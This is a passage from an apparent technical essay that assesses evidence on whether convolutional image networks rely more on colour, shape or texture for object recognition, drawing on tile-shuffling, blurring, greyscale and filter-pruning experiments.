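Another approach is to give objects the wrong colour. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition (2020)* proposes comparing greyscale images with wrongly coloured ones to measure the effect of incorrect colour. Flachot made a similar comparison in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 by changing the hues in photographs while keeping their pattern of light and dark. Accuracy was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original on the colour wheel, where it fell below accuracy on greyscale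 images. A network that ignored colour would have given the same answers to the greyscale and recoloured images. The extra loss measures the effect of false colour rather than the benefit of correct colour.

Colour seems to matter much more for some classes than for others. Burgert and colleagues tested all thousand ImageNet classes and found that 94.2% depended more on local shape than on colour, and 77.6% depended more on texture. Colour therefore mattered at least as much as local shape in about 58 classes, and at least as much as texture in about 224. The examples they give of these colour-dependent classes are man-made objects such as sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots and chains. This is somewhat unexpected, because psychologists have found that colour helps people recognise fruit more than man-made objects. Some of the examples may be there by chance, so it would be better to retest them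 on new photographs before trying to explain them.

### Shape and texture

Even if colour usually matters least, shape may not matter more than texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Image networks usually named the texture, while people usually named the shape. On this evidence, Abbasi-Asl and Yu would have been right to play down colour but wrong to put shape first.

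Burgert and colleagues object that the experiment measures which cue determines the answer when two conflict, not how much a network relies on each in an ordinary photograph. They also note that the "texture" included colours and pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

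They therefore weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using 3 × 3 tiles for global shape and 6 × 6 for local shape. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that remained:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
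|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy by far the most. With modern training, the same architecture was more than twice as accurate under that disruption, so the result depends on how a network was trained as well as on its design.

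Shuffling tiles also creates false edges where the tiles meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the false edges from a shuffled image over the original one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the ResNet50 with basic training kept 54% of its accuracy with the drawn edges and 7% with real shuffling, so the false edges account for only part of the loss.

A harder problem is that nobody knows whether shuffling 36 tiles and smoothing surfaces are equally strong interventions. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match them. They described each image by its patterns at several scales and positions, and found the combinations that best separated the 16 categories in normal photographs. They then calculated

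J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − (J for altered images / J for normal images)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which mainly reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blurring than under warping, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

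Something other than the matching may have reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how they altered images. They warped images instead of shuffling tiles, and blurred them with a filter that does not preserve edges. In their pilot study, before any matching, the convolutional networks already kept less accuracy on average under blurring (68.3%) than under warping (72.3%). Blurring also weakened the images' edges considerably, so it damaged shape as well as texture. The measure of damage also depends on the patterns chosen to describe images, so a different choice could match different pairs of blurred and warped images.

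The two studies' results conflict on shape and texture but agree on colour for these broad categories. In the pilot study, converting images to greyscale did the least damage in all ten networks, and the convolutional networks kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average. Jiang and colleagues did not put greyscale on their matched scale, so the small loss could mean either that the networks make little use of colour or that colour does little to distinguish these 16 categories.

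Other kinds of image can reverse the order. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the collections, which included pictures of skin and blood cells. Reducing texture harmed networks for aerial photographs more than networks for everyday photographs or medical images. The claim that shape comes first therefore holds at most for certain networks and certain photographs.

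### Judging the four claims

The ranking supports a modest claim about how much accuracy the network loses without a filter. At each early step, deleting one of these colour filters reduced AlexNet's accuracy on the scoring images less than deleting any other remaining filter would have. This doesn't show that AlexNet could lose all its colour filters with little loss of accuracy. The low scores of single colour filters in AlexNet and VGG-M's large loss of accuracy on greyscale images would fit the idea that colour filters duplicate one another, but these results come from different networks. Removing all the colour filters from AlexNet together would test this more directly.

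Colour filters probably matter more for some classes than for others, given the greyscale results, but the pruning count does not test this. Abbasi-Asl and Yu did compare accuracy class by class after compressing each layer. Depending on the layer, between 37% and 49% of classes ended no more than 3 points below their original accuracy, and the rest lost more. But those layers had lost filters of many kinds, and some of the variation between classes must be chance.

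The evidence does not support dividing the filters into colour filters that recognition can do without and shape filters that it needs. Abbasi-Asl and Yu did not compare matched groups of filters on a colour task and a shape task, and many of the colour filters probably detect edges too.

**The filter detects a named feature, and the network uses it to detect that feature.** In the first layer, a filter's weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so anyone can check whether it responds to colour. The weights are better evidence of what a filter responds to than any drop in accuracy. But the conclusion about shape also requires knowing what the remaining filters detect and how the network uses them. Some respond to edges that could belong to either an outline or a texture, and counting the deleted colour filters doesn't show which of the two the network uses those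 edges to detect.
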